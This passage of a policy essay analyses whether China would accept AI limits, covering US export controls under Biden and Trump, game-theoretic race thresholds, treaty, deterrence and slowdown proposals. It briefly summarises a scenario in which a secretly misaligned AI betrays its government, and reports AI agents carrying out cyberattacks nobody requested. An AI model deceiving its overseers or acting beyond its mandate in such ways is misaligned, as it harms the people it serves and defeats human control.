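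Amodei comes closest to predicting that China would refuse limits in *The Adolescence of Technology*. If all the companies in democratic countries slowed down, he writes, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going", and he doesn't see how anyone could convince them to stop. His reasons are that AI has enormous economic and military value and that there is no meaningful way to enforce a halt. Neither reason is specific to the Chinese Communist Party, and good verification would weaken the second by providing some of the missing enforcement.

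Amodei makes an exception for biological weapons, where he sees some chance of global restraint because "even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks". This appeal to shared interests could extend to loss of control if Chinese leaders came to see it as an equal danger to themselves. By September 2026, Amodei was proposing a worldwide slowdown.

### What Chinese leaders say they want

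Transformer dates American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Chhabra relies on Xi's remarks at a Politburo study session in April 2025, where he called on China to "face up to the gap" in basic theory and key technologies and to "firmly seize the initiative in AI". Chhabra also cites John Garnaut, a former Australian government adviser, who argued in 2017 that Xi had revived an ideology running from Lenin through Stalin and Mao, and that Xi's project of total ideological control "does not stop at China's borders".

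A country can want to lead and still accept limits. The American AI Action Plan opens by describing a race for "global dominance", but that alone does not prove Washington would refuse a treaty. Xi's remarks at the study session are what we would expect from the leader of any large country that had fallen behind, so they are weak evidence either way about whether China would accept limits.

Chhabra's own claim is stronger than the quotations. He says the Party "does not seek complementarity or coexistence" with the United States. He thinks a trade of American technology for Chinese rare earths would last only until China could make everything itself. If he is right, Beijing would honor a deal to limit its AI in exchange for chips only while it still needed the chips.

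Chhabra's main evidence is "dual circulation", an economic strategy that he describes as freeing China from foreign inputs while making other countries depend on Chinese products. Export controls give China an obvious reason to want freedom from foreign inputs, but Anthropic points out that Beijing began its big chip programmes years before the controls, so the programmes cannot simply be a reaction to them. Chhabra's reading is plausible for trade. It is less convincing for an agreement in which each side holds back because the other does, since China could become self-sufficient in chips and still fear an unrestrained American AI programme.

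### Where these authors leave room for talks

None of these authors claims that China would reject every possible agreement. Chhabra's testimony leaves out talks with Beijing and instead proposes voluntary safety standards among allies. The others mostly want the United States to secure a lead before holding talks. Anthropic supports discussing safety with Chinese experts, but thinks such talks are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead. It also says a lead is necessary for getting favorable terms from authoritarian states. It does not consider limits that both sides could verify.

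Aschenbrenner describes the terms he would offer once an American victory was clear. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety rules and a ban on the spread of dangerous AI.

Amodei's offer in *Machines of Loving Grace* is part of what he calls an "entente strategy". A coalition of democracies would offer to share AI's benefits and use military superiority as pressure until its worst adversaries preferred to "give up competing with democracies". Transformer summarises this as requiring authoritarian countries to become liberal democracies, which is a harsher demand than Amodei makes.

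Even so, the two offers differ on interference in China's politics, which would probably matter most to the Party. Aschenbrenner promises noninterference. Amodei hopes that democracies will "win the information war", and he imagines every dissident carrying an AI that gives advice on how to topple a dictator and that the dictator cannot block. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he wants democratic intelligence services to weaken autocracies from the inside. A leadership that expected this treatment would see losing the race as the end of its rule, and would have a strong reason to keep racing.

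Both offers are also hard to trust. Aschenbrenner thinks an early treaty would be too tempting to break, but under his plan China would sign when the United States already had a decisive advantage. Nothing would then stop Washington from breaking its promise of noninterference. China might prefer a weaker agreement made earlier, while it could still retaliate.

### The charge that the race is a fiction

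Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, rejects the premise that China is racing. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he argues that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win. In his account, the stronger versions of the race story come almost entirely from the West, and the real contest to build human-level AI is between companies based mainly in the United States. Many people who promote the story also benefit from it, through investments or lighter regulation. He worries that the story could become a self-fulfilling prophecy.

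Transformer reports that China's "AI Plus" blueprint does not mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most mental work. It also reports that the government has not moved to pool the country's computing power, which a serious state-led attempt to build AGI would require, and that Chinese planners compare AI to electricity or the steam engine.

Aschenbrenner could accept all of this. In 2024 he wrote about what the Party would do "if and when" it woke up to AGI, assuming it had not yet done so. The evidence therefore counts against Americans who say that Beijing is already racing to superintelligence, but it doesn't settle whether his forecast is right. It also doesn't show that China would accept limits. A government that sees AI as a new kind of electricity may have no interest in a treaty about superintelligence, and may suspect that the treaty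 is really meant to hold back its economy.

Many examples support the charge of self-interest. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook warned senators that restricting American work on facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In 2024, opponents of a California bill on safety testing said it would "let China take the lead on AI". Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests mostly in energy, chips and data centres and is now said to manage over $1.5 billion. Anthropic competes with the Chinese laboratories whose chip supply it wants to cut, although Chhabra says the company gave up revenue by refusing to serve Chinese-owned firms.

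People can profit from true claims, so these interests are a reason to check the evidence, not a substitute for checking it. It is more telling that people who agree on the rivalry favor opposite policies. Anthropic wants to deny China advanced chips. Nvidia, which makes them, argues that America wins by sharing its technology with the world, and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, thought it better for Chinese AI to run on American chips. They disagree about how chip sales affect American power, and no description of the Party could settle that question.

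Transformer's article draws on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote with three co-authors about technology companies and the race story. The article examines selected advertisements, lobbying campaigns and congressional hearings. Its only count of race rhetoric is the number of times OpenAI's submission mentions China. The examples show that influential people have used the race story to get what they wanted, but not how common the rhetoric is or whether it has grown. Measuring that would require a defined sample of documents and a fixed way of coding them.

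Some critics oversimplify the race advocates' views. Current Affairs accuses Amodei of dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies. But when he lists those who might use AI to seize power, in order of severity, he puts democracies with advanced AI second, after China and ahead of every other dictatorship. He also includes AI companies like his own, and he wants firm legal limits on what democracies may do to their own citizens.

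### The security dilemma

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, make the fullest case that race advocates overlook how American actions look from Beijing. They see no sign yet that China is determined to race to superintelligence, and warn that an American sprint could provoke it into racing.

They also explain why this rivalry could be harder to manage than earlier arms races. Governments can count planes and missiles, but they cannot reliably measure a rival's AI. Each might therefore think it could win a war, or fear that it was about to fall hopelessly behind. Either might strike early in a crisis if it feared, even wrongly, that AI would soon let the other find its submarines or shoot down its missiles. A race would also push both sides to automate more military decisions, which would leave leaders less time to think.

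The American AI Action Plan appeared shortly before the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that one Chinese participant at the conference said the plan's opening line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is a single remark, and a Chinese participant has reasons to blame Washington. But it suggests how American statements could lower p without any change in the Party's character.

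Race advocates partly acknowledge the problem. Aschenbrenner expects "tremendous" incentives for first strikes, and the offer he would make to China late in the race is partly meant to prevent a desperate attack on Western AI projects. Amodei says that export controls are meant to prevent military dominance, and that everyone should share AI's benefits in science and medicine. But they leave out the feedback that Jervis described. If China responds to tighter controls by building its own chips and hiding its work, Americans may count that as further evidence of hostility.

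Max Tegmark argues in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that Amodei's strategy is against America's security interests, whatever one thinks of China. The Cairo Review warns that winner-takes-all thinking in Washington raises the risk of a war, possibly over Taiwan.

### If the guess is wrong

The best reply to all these critics is that the United States may not get a second chance. Aschenbrenner concedes that a Party with superintelligence might leave other countries alone, but he would not bet on it, because AI could remove every historical threat to a dictator's rule. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei describes how a loss might become permanent: if each generation of AI helps build the next, the country in front may keep pulling away. He is also unsure that nuclear weapons would still deter a country with a large advantage in AI, and he thinks the stakes are too high to rely on them.

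This argument doesn't depend on any particular belief about what the Party wants, because it works by lowering S, the payoff from holding back while China races. In the earlier assurance game, the United States had to be 73 percent sure that China would hold back. If S falls from −5 to −60, to represent permanent domination, that threshold rises to about 95 percent, which is more confidence than any speech or safety law could provide.

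People disagree about how permanent the loss would be. Critics of the race metaphor writing in Lawfare argue that AI competition has no finish line, since people quickly copy and distill new knowledge. Anthropic agrees and describes a continuing contest, but it also expects an advantage in computing power to compound, because more chips allow more experiments, which lead to better algorithms. Chinese laboratories have so far stayed within months of the frontier, partly through the copying that Anthropic complains about, which is some evidence that leads don't last. That pattern may not hold once AI does most of the research and companies stop selling access to their best models.

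The race itself can also cause irreversible loss. Rendall and colleagues point out that the winner of a hurried race could permanently lose control of the superintelligence it had built. In the same example, if an open race is nearly as bad as Chinese domination, with P at −55 instead of 3, the threshold falls from 95 percent to about 63 percent. An adviser who counts only one of these permanent losses will get a misleading answer.

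Chinese leaders can make the same calculation about an American lead. Aschenbrenner and Amodei both write that the leader might dominate everyone else permanently, and Amodei adds that democracies should use their advantage against autocratic rule. Given these statements, Beijing would also need to be very sure of Washington's intentions before it held back.

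## What US executive strategy assumed about China, 2023 to 2025

In speeches, executive orders and export rules, American presidents and their officials have seldom said what limits on AI they think Beijing would accept, so we have to infer their views from what they ordered and what they left out. Joe Biden's officials cut off China's supply of the best AI chips while holding talks with Beijing about AI risk. Donald Trump's officials wrote about winning a race and hardly mentioned talks, yet by the end of 2025 Trump had agreed to let China buy a chip that Biden's rules had barred.

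### Biden: denying chips while talking about risk

For years the US government had tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its rivals in key technologies. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, abandoned this "sliding scale" approach in a September speech, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022). He said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips. He described a competitor, evidently China, that was determined to overtake American technology and ready to spend almost without limit. He also argued that sanctions on Russia, which had forced it to put dishwasher chips in military equipment, showed how export controls could harm an adversary. He did not mention negotiating with China.

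Three weeks later the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to require licences, which it would normally refuse, to sell China chips that were very fast and could also exchange data quickly with other chips. It also restricted the tools for making advanced chips. Nvidia responded with versions of its best chips that had slower connections. In October 2023 BIS replaced the test of connection speed with limits on processing power, which covered those versions too. Nvidia then designed another chip, the H20, to stay under the new limits. In December 2024 BIS added controls on the fast memory that AI chips depend on, and restricted sales to 140 more companies, most of them Chinese.

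Export controls work without China's consent, so these rules do not depend on a belief that China would break an agreement. Their main public justification was China's military use of AI, which suggests that officials would not count on Beijing to restrain that use itself. A press report reproduced on the Longterm Wiki described the 2023 controls as a broader effort to slow China's AI development. If that was the aim, no promise about safety would have been enough to get the controls eased, whereas Beijing might in principle have earned some relief from controls meant only to keep AI out of weapons by accepting checks on military use.

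Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on safe and trustworthy AI, thirteen days after BIS tightened its export controls in 2023. The order required American developers to tell the government about their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests. It also committed the government to promoting safety principles with other countries, "including our competitors". Biden was willing to impose reporting duties on American laboratories without waiting for China to do the same, although these duties did not limit what anyone could build. He also seems to have thought that a competitor might share some American safety principles.

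The White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024) followed a year later. CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* calls it by far the most comprehensive document of its kind. Biden warned in it that, without government help, American companies might soon be unable to match competitors' spending on AI research, and that foreign states "almost certainly" aimed to obtain American AI advances for their own security goals. But he gave the State Department 120 days to write a strategy for international AI norms, including guidance on "engaging with competitors". He cited the regimes against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as precedents.

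That comparison is the closest any of these documents comes to the idea of binding limits on AI. The nuclear and chemical regimes have inspectors and can restrict what a state builds, but Biden asked the State Department only for a strategy on shared definitions, norms and standards. The strategy was due on 21 February 2025, a month after he left office.

Sullivan presented the memorandum to military officers in *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* (2024). He said America's rivals were "unlikely to be bound by the same principles" and values as the United States while explaining why the American military and intelligence services had to adopt AI faster. The American principles he went on to describe included avoiding bias and keeping human oversight. A government could reject some of these and still fear losing control of AI, so his remark does not necessarily mean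 that China does not care about AI safety.

In the same speech he said the United States "should always be willing to engage in dialogue" with China, to better understand the risks and correct misperceptions. He noted that China had co-sponsored an American resolution on AI at the United Nations. White House spokesperson Adrienne Watson called communication with China on AI risk "an important part of responsibly managing competition" (The Columbian, 2024). In these statements, neither he nor Watson proposed that either country limit its frontier models.

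### How the two halves fitted together

Denying China chips while talking to it can be a consistent strategy. In the threshold formula, a longer American lead raises S, because a country far ahead can better survive being cheated. Talks might raise p, the chance that China holds back, by removing misunderstandings. But the controls could persuade Beijing that Washington wanted to keep China down permanently, which would lower p.

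Biden's officials did not offer to relax export controls in return for restraint. They told reporters before the two governments met in Geneva in May 2024 that American technology protection policies were not up for negotiation. The main result of the contacts was a joint statement that November on keeping nuclear weapons under human control. The statement took more than a year to negotiate, according to Arab News, and included no way of checking compliance. The Biden record therefore shows that officials thought China would make a narrow promise that suited both sides, but they never found out whether it would accept verifiable limits in exchange for chips.

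Chhabra, then a White House official, helped lead the American delegation in Geneva, according to the *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024). If he already held the view of the Party that he later gave to senators, he evidently thought talking to a hostile government was still worthwhile.

One week before Biden left office, BIS issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the diffusion rule. It extended the chip controls to most of the world and, for the first time, restricted exports of the trained parameters of some advanced closed models. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025) describes three groups of countries: eighteen allies were exempt, about 120 countries faced caps on how many chips they could buy, and China, Russia, Iran and North Korea could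 buy none.

A country in the middle group could double its cap by signing an agreement with Washington on security and export controls. So the administration had already built a system for trading chips for commitments, and it left China out. That choice is equally consistent with believing that China would break any commitment and with believing that China would keep its word but was too dangerous to supply on any terms.

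In May 2025, Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the AI diffusion rule and told its officials not to enforce it (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, 2025). The department objected that the rule burdened American companies and offended dozens of friendly countries. The withdrawal left the older controls on China in place and is not evidence that the administration had changed its view of Beijing.

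### Trump: dominance without a forecast

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day in office. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The only obstacles it identifies are Biden's policies, which Trump told agencies to suspend or rescind where they conflicted with the new goal. The order doesn't mention China or any other rival, so it doesn't show what Trump thought Beijing would accept.

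Vice President JD Vance went further at a summit in Paris in February 2025, saying that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", as The Washington Times (2025) reported, though he added that safety concerns would not "go out the window". In *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he accused unnamed authoritarian regimes of stealing AI and using it for surveillance and propaganda. He promised to "close pathways to adversaries attaining AI capabilities that threaten all of our people", and warned that partnering with such regimes "never pays off in the long-term".

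In that last remark, Vance was warning other countries against buying subsidised cameras and telecoms equipment. Such purchases are a different kind of partnership from an arms agreement with inspectors, so the remark doesn't show that he thought China could not be trusted with a treaty. His view of limits is clearer in his closing story about handling a sword that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette. He compared AI to weapons that are dangerous in the wrong hands and serve liberty in the right ones. If the danger lies entirely in who holds the weapon, a deal that restrains both sides also restrains those who would use it well. The analogy doesn't account for weapons that their owners cannot control.

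Vance was less certain. In May 2025, the columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too and Americans could end up under Chinese AI. His answer expresses an uncertain belief about p. Sixteen months later, Bessent stated Vance's worry as a fact.

Trump's most detailed strategy is the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), published in July under the title *Winning the Race*. Its introduction, which CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025) reprints with comments, compares the contest over AI to the space race, whereas Biden's memorandum had used weapons treaties as its precedents. Someone who thinks of AI as a space race will expect one side to win and see no need for the other's consent.

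The White House does acknowledge in the plan that the inner workings of frontier AI systems "are poorly understood". It recommends research on how to interpret and control them, because unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. It also recommends testing whether American models could help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons, partly because adversaries will probably have similar capabilities later. It does not suggest that China's leaders might share these worries.

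China appears in the plan mostly as a source of unwelcome influence. The White House wants American diplomats to oppose that influence in international bodies, where it says Chinese companies are trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It also wants government testers to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points. The plan recommends gathering intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects and using features on advanced chips to confirm that the chips are not in prohibited countries. Negotiators could use similar tools to verify an agreement, but the plan recommends them only for competition and for enforcing export controls.

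None of the recommendations in the White House plan concerns limits that China and the United States would both accept. The plan does not argue that such limits are impossible, but its goals give little reason to seek them. In game theory terms, it reads as if the United States were in deadlock, preferring an open race that it expects to win to having both sides stop. A president with those preferences would have no reason to ask whether China would keep a deal. Officials may have held a different view in private, but the published strategy did not require one.

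### Why a government that wanted to win sold chips

In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China by requiring a licence for it. According to *How the White House's Action Plan Aims to Build AI Leadership*, the administration promised in mid-July to let Nvidia and its competitor AMD sell advanced chips there. Nine days after Nvidia announced the change, the White House published its AI Action Plan, which calls denying computing power to foreign adversaries "a matter of both geostrategic competition and national security". In August the two companies agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from these sales.

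Trump went much further in December 2025, when he announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved customers in China and that the government would take 25 percent. BIS's 2023 measure of processing power multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each calculation. Its main limit is 4,800, while the H20 scores about 2,400 and the H200 about 15,800. By then the H200 was a generation behind Nvidia's best chips, so Trump had in effect returned to the sliding scale that Sullivan abandoned in 2022.

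Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, connected the July reversal to a deal over rare-earth magnets, according to Newsio's *Commerce Secretary Lutnick says China is only getting Nvidia's 4th best AI* (2025). In April, China had restricted exports of these magnets, which American carmakers and arms manufacturers depend on. If this was the real reason, the administration expected Beijing to keep a bargain as long as each side could watch the other's shipments and stop its own. That is a limited form of belief (a), because it concerns trade, not AI. It also means Washington gave up some of its leverage over chips to get magnets, when it might have asked for limits on AI development.

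This kind of trade is hard to reconcile with the most pessimistic view of the race. An official who thought that falling behind would mean permanent Chinese domination would set S extremely low and would be unlikely to exchange AI chips for magnets. The official might still agree if the magnet shortage was an emergency, or if the H20 was too weak to affect who won. David Sacks, then at the White House, made the second argument. He called the H20 a "deprecated chip" and said the United States should not sell China its best chips, as Lowe (2025) reported in *US Shouldn't Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*. This argument is much weaker for the H200, which is more powerful.

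In the same interview, Lutnick also said that the sales would keep China dependent on American technology. Quartz reported him saying that China was "more than capable of building their own" chips, so the United States should stay one step ahead of what China could make and get Chinese developers "addicted" to American products. Sacks similarly wanted to take market share from Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer. Both men relied on a belief about China's capability, that it would soon have adequate chips whatever Washington did. Their only assumption about intentions was that Chinese companies would keep buying the better product even if their government wanted self-sufficiency.

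Lutnick's policy was also looser than the old sliding scale. Under the scale, American officials decided what to sell by looking at America's best chips, but under his policy they would look at China's best, so every improvement by Huawei would be a reason to sell China something more powerful. Announcing the aim also made it harder to achieve, because Chinese authorities told companies to halt H20 orders after his remark, according to Tom's Hardware's *China tells tech giants to halt Nvidia H20 orders*. Biden's officials had worried about other countries' dependence on China. Sullivan warned in 2024 that Chinese technology could leave developing countries open to coercion, as NDTV's *Could Make Countries Vulnerable To Coercion* (2024) reported.

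Commercial lobbying is the simplest explanation. Nvidia stood to earn billions of dollars, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump a few days before the July reversal. The government's 15 percent share of the revenue suggests that money mattered to the government too, since taking a share does not make the chips less useful to the Chinese military. If lobbying was decisive, we can learn almost nothing from the sales about what officials believed about Beijing. But the timing of the meeting does not prove that it caused the reversal, and Huang made the same argument about dependence that Lutnick and Sacks made in public.

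These explanations can all be partly true. The contradiction is also smaller if by "winning" officials meant something other than military superiority. According to the Action Plan's introduction, the country with "the largest AI ecosystem" will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. By that definition, every Chinese company that builds on Nvidia's chips adds to the American ecosystem, so selling chips to China is a way to win. But in the plan's sections on export controls, the chips themselves are the advantage, and America should keep them from its adversaries.

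### Did beliefs about China drive the policy?

The Trump administration blocked sales of the H20 chip to China in April 2025, allowed them in July and allowed sales of a far stronger chip in December. Officials gave no sign over those months that they had come to trust Beijing more, and the Action Plan still treated China as a rival to be denied computing power. Something other than a new view of Chinese intentions must therefore explain the reversals, perhaps pressure over magnets, Nvidia's arguments or a higher opinion of Huawei.

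Biden's policy is harder to judge because it changed so little. His officials tightened the controls as companies found ways around them. We would expect this from officials who firmly believed that China was hostile, but also from officials who simply wanted the largest possible lead, whatever China intended. When Sullivan announced that goal in 2022, the reason he gave was that the chips were foundational. A senior official who briefed reporters on the 2024 memorandum said that "countries like China recognize similar opportunities" to transform their own militaries and intelligence services with AI, according to SpaceDaily. The official was inferring China's aims from the uses Americans had found for AI. Anyone could make the same inference about any large military power, and it doesn't show whether that power would accept a deal.

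Officials write public documents knowing that Beijing, allies and American companies will read them. Their frankest assessment of Chinese intentions may be in intelligence reports or in the classified annex to Biden's memorandum, which covers, among other things, how to counter adversaries' use of AI. But the published record does not show that either administration studied whether China would accept limits, concluded that it would not, and raced for that reason. Both decided to stay ahead. Biden's officials also held talks with China on shared risks, which Trump's 2025 strategy left out.

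| Document or decision | Would China accept limits? | Does China value safety for its own sake? | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls, 2022 to 2024 | Not addressed; controls need no consent | Not addressed; distrust of China's military use | Deny advanced chips and tools |
| Executive Order 14110 | Competitors may share some principles | Not stated | Reporting duties for American developers |
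| Sullivan's speeches | Talks are worthwhile (2024 only); no limits proposed | Rivals unlikely to share American principles | Largest possible lead, later with dialogue |
| National Security Memorandum | Shared norms may be possible | Not stated | Faster military adoption, guidance on engaging competitors |
| Diffusion rule | No terms offered to China | Not stated | Worldwide chip controls, later withdrawn |
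| Executive Order 14179 | Unmentioned | Unmentioned | Dominance through deregulation |
| Vance in Paris | Partnering with authoritarian regimes does not pay | Such regimes misuse AI | Build faster, close off adversaries' access |
| AI Action Plan | Unmentioned, and irrelevant to its goals | Unmentioned | Win the race, enforce export controls |
| H20 and H200 sales | China may keep a trade bargain | Irrelevant to the reasons given | Sell chips below the American best |

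## Proposals for treaties, deterrence and conditional slowdowns

Biden and Trump could try to stay ahead of China without its agreement. Alternatives to an outright race require China to sign a treaty, threaten sabotage or slow down its own companies, depending on the proposal. These proposals depend on different assumptions about China, so evidence against one may not weaken another.

### A treaty that relies on fear

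Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues, all at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted the kind of treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares want in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Members would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². That is a low ceiling, since DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations for R1, which it released in January 2025.

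Members would also ban research into better algorithms. By the proposal's estimate, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three every year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a training run too small to monitor could produce a model as capable as one trained at the ceiling today.

The authors concede that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to agree to any of this. They expect both governments, China's included, to find the political will once leaders understand the danger, and think that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction should be enough. They write that each government will assume the other is hiding chips. To check that both comply, intelligence agencies and police would track down existing chips, and inspectors would monitor how their owners use them.

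The weak point is the claim that fear will lead to restraint, because a frightened government may still race, as Katzke and Futerman's example showed. The draft partly answers this by proposing to offer China equal standing and give up the American lead, and it lists losing that lead as a drawback. But its forecast is hard to test, because if Beijing refuses to negotiate, the authors can always say that China's leaders don't yet understand the risk.

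Their forecast would be wrong if Chinese leaders described extinction as a real possibility, received a reciprocal offer with inspections, and sped up anyway. They suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, which could test the forecast sooner. A leadership that claimed to fear extinction but turned down even these modest measures would be unlikely to accept a halt lasting decades.

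### Deterrence without goodwill

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect China to act only out of self-interest. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's AI chief. They argue that a state would have reason to sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence, because the rival could either lose control of the system and endanger everyone or keep control and dominate everyone else. A threatened state could secretly corrupt a training run, launch cyberattacks or, as a last resort, bomb data centres. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear age's mutual assured destruction.

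In the payoff table, sabotage lowers T, the value of racing while the other side holds back, because a state that pulls ahead may never get to use its lead. For this to work, China has to fear an American victory enough to risk a confrontation, but it doesn't have to sign anything or care about safety for its own sake.

*Superintelligence Strategy* rejects a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it, such as hacking. It argues that without the threat of force, "treaties will be reneged". It also rejects an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence, since satellites would easily spot it and China would respond while it was being built. The paper therefore assumes that ambition would lead China to break an unenforced promise and that fear would lead it to try to stop the United States from winning.

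Their strategy depends as much on what China can do as on what it wants. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a standoff of this kind is stable only if each side can see what the other is building and sabotage it. Its precedents include American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and American ones on North Korea's. North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway, which suggests that sabotage may only delay a determined state. The targets were also much weaker than the attackers, whereas the United States and China could each do the other far more harm in return.

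Better security could also undermine the standoff. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very hard to hack or sabotage covertly, missile attacks would be the only threat left, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and his co-authors themselves want laboratories to protect their models from theft by terrorists and rogue states, and some of those defences would also keep out Chinese saboteurs.

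*Superintelligence Strategy* claims that the AI superpowers already deter each other with the threat of sabotage. The events of 2026 are mild evidence against that. In September, Amodei wrote publicly that AI was starting to build its own successors across the industry, which is the kind of project that ought to provoke a threat. In the replies that newspapers reported, Beijing accused America of seeking hegemony but did not threaten sabotage. A threat can deter only people who know about it, but Beijing may have made threats in private, or it may not have believed Amodei. If China came to believe that an American company was close to superintelligence and still did nothing, the case for relying on deterrence would collapse.

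### A deal struck by machines

In *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, the United States first pools its companies' computing power to protect its lead over China. In one of the two endings, it then uses part of that lead to replace a dangerous AI with systems that people can understand better. The United States and China reach a deal in 2028, when superintelligent AIs are advising both governments. The Chinese AI is secretly misaligned, and it betrays the Communist Party to the Americans in return for resources in space.

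The Party's attitude to limits hardly matters in this ending. China signs when it is behind, on the advice of an AI that is working against it. If a Chinese laboratory had built an AI loyal to the Party, the secret half of the bargain would have been impossible, and the Party might have held out for better terms. The scenario shows one way a country could slow down while keeping its lead, but it is not evidence of how Beijing would behave, because Beijing's choices in it are invented.

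### Preparing to slow down

On 28 July 2026, staff of the leading AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. The think tank IFP reports that more than 1,300 employees signed it, and summarises it in three claims: the companies are close to fully automating AI research, doing so would pose serious risks, and building the option to slow down is a good response. The signatories asked the US government to build that option through international coordination. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* says the tools they had in mind would let both countries pace AI research without naively trusting each other.

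The signatories asked for an option rather than an immediate slowdown, so they could be fairly pessimistic about China and still be right. In the earlier assurance game, where R was 10, T was 7 and P was 3, an adviser who put p, the probability that China would hold back, at 0.6 would race, for an expected payoff of 5.4. If verification let the United States see China's choice before making its own, it could match that choice, and the expected payoff would rise to 7.2. Even an adviser who put p at 0.1 would gain 0.3. Only someone who thought China would never hold back, or that the verification tools could never work, would see no value in the option.

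IFP recommends using the existing dialogue between the two governments to write joint guidelines and prepare the checks. If Beijing refused even to discuss them, building the tools would look much less worthwhile.

### Slowing down by the length of a lead

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on limits to the pace of AI progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible".

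This reversed Amodei's position in January. According to *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA* (Puel, 2026), he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up AI research and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody asked for, in the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. Neither development involved China. Amodei changed his policy because he had become more worried about the technology, without any new trust in Beijing.

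Amodei's distrust of China still limits how much of a slowdown he would accept. In his essay, as reported in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), he argues that democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead over projects associated with the Communist Party, because otherwise those projects could pull ahead. He expects them to "run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". Even if they avoided an accident, he thinks they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

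Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two for safety research, but the lead is probably too short for that, since estimates from 2026 mostly put it at three to eight months. For him to get the rest of that time, China would have to slow down by choice or be slowed down by others. If a Chinese company caught up, his rule would not allow the democracies to slow down without a deal.

Evidence that Chinese laboratories were as careful as American ones would remove one of Amodei's two reasons for the rule but leave the military one. Bauschard objects that Amodei fears AI will escape human control yet assumes it would obey Beijing, which isn't quite fair because Amodei considers both possibilities. Bauschard makes a stronger point when he asks how a small lead in models would become military domination, which also takes factories, energy and trained soldiers.

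In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. On 6 December he wrote that neither Anthropic nor the American industry should pause alone, but that he would support "a truly global, verifiable pause that included China". He called the chances of achieving one "very low", especially of keeping it going for long, but wrote that "we should try". The longer quotations in International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026) show that the two positions are closer than they look. A pause that China also observed would meet his objection about authoritarian states, though not his objection that it would delay AI's benefits.

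He thinks a looser global slowdown is more realistic. Democracies would regulate the pace at home. Chip controls, tighter laboratory security and a crackdown on distillation would slow China enough to make this feasible. The two sides would negotiate some restraint, such as incident hotlines and a ban on the most horrific military uses. China would also slow itself "a bit", because AI is a "mundane political threat" to the Party, as its technology companies once were.

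In that last scenario, the Party would be protecting its own rule, without an agreement and without any special fear of an AI disaster, so the forecast fits neither belief (a) nor belief (b). Aschenbrenner mentioned the same possibility in 2024 but declined to count on it. The precedent Amodei cites, the crackdown that began in 2020, does show that the Party will give up some growth for control. Chinese regulators blocked the financial technology company Ant Group from listing its shares and later fined Alibaba, at a high cost to investors.

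But the Party could deal with the political threat by censoring chatbots and deciding who may use the strongest models, while its laboratories kept training better ones. Such rules would slow the release of AI more than its development. Amodei's forecast would look much stronger if Beijing limited training runs or automated research for political security. If it doesn't, democracies that follow his rule will have less time than he hopes.

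### Bargaining for parity

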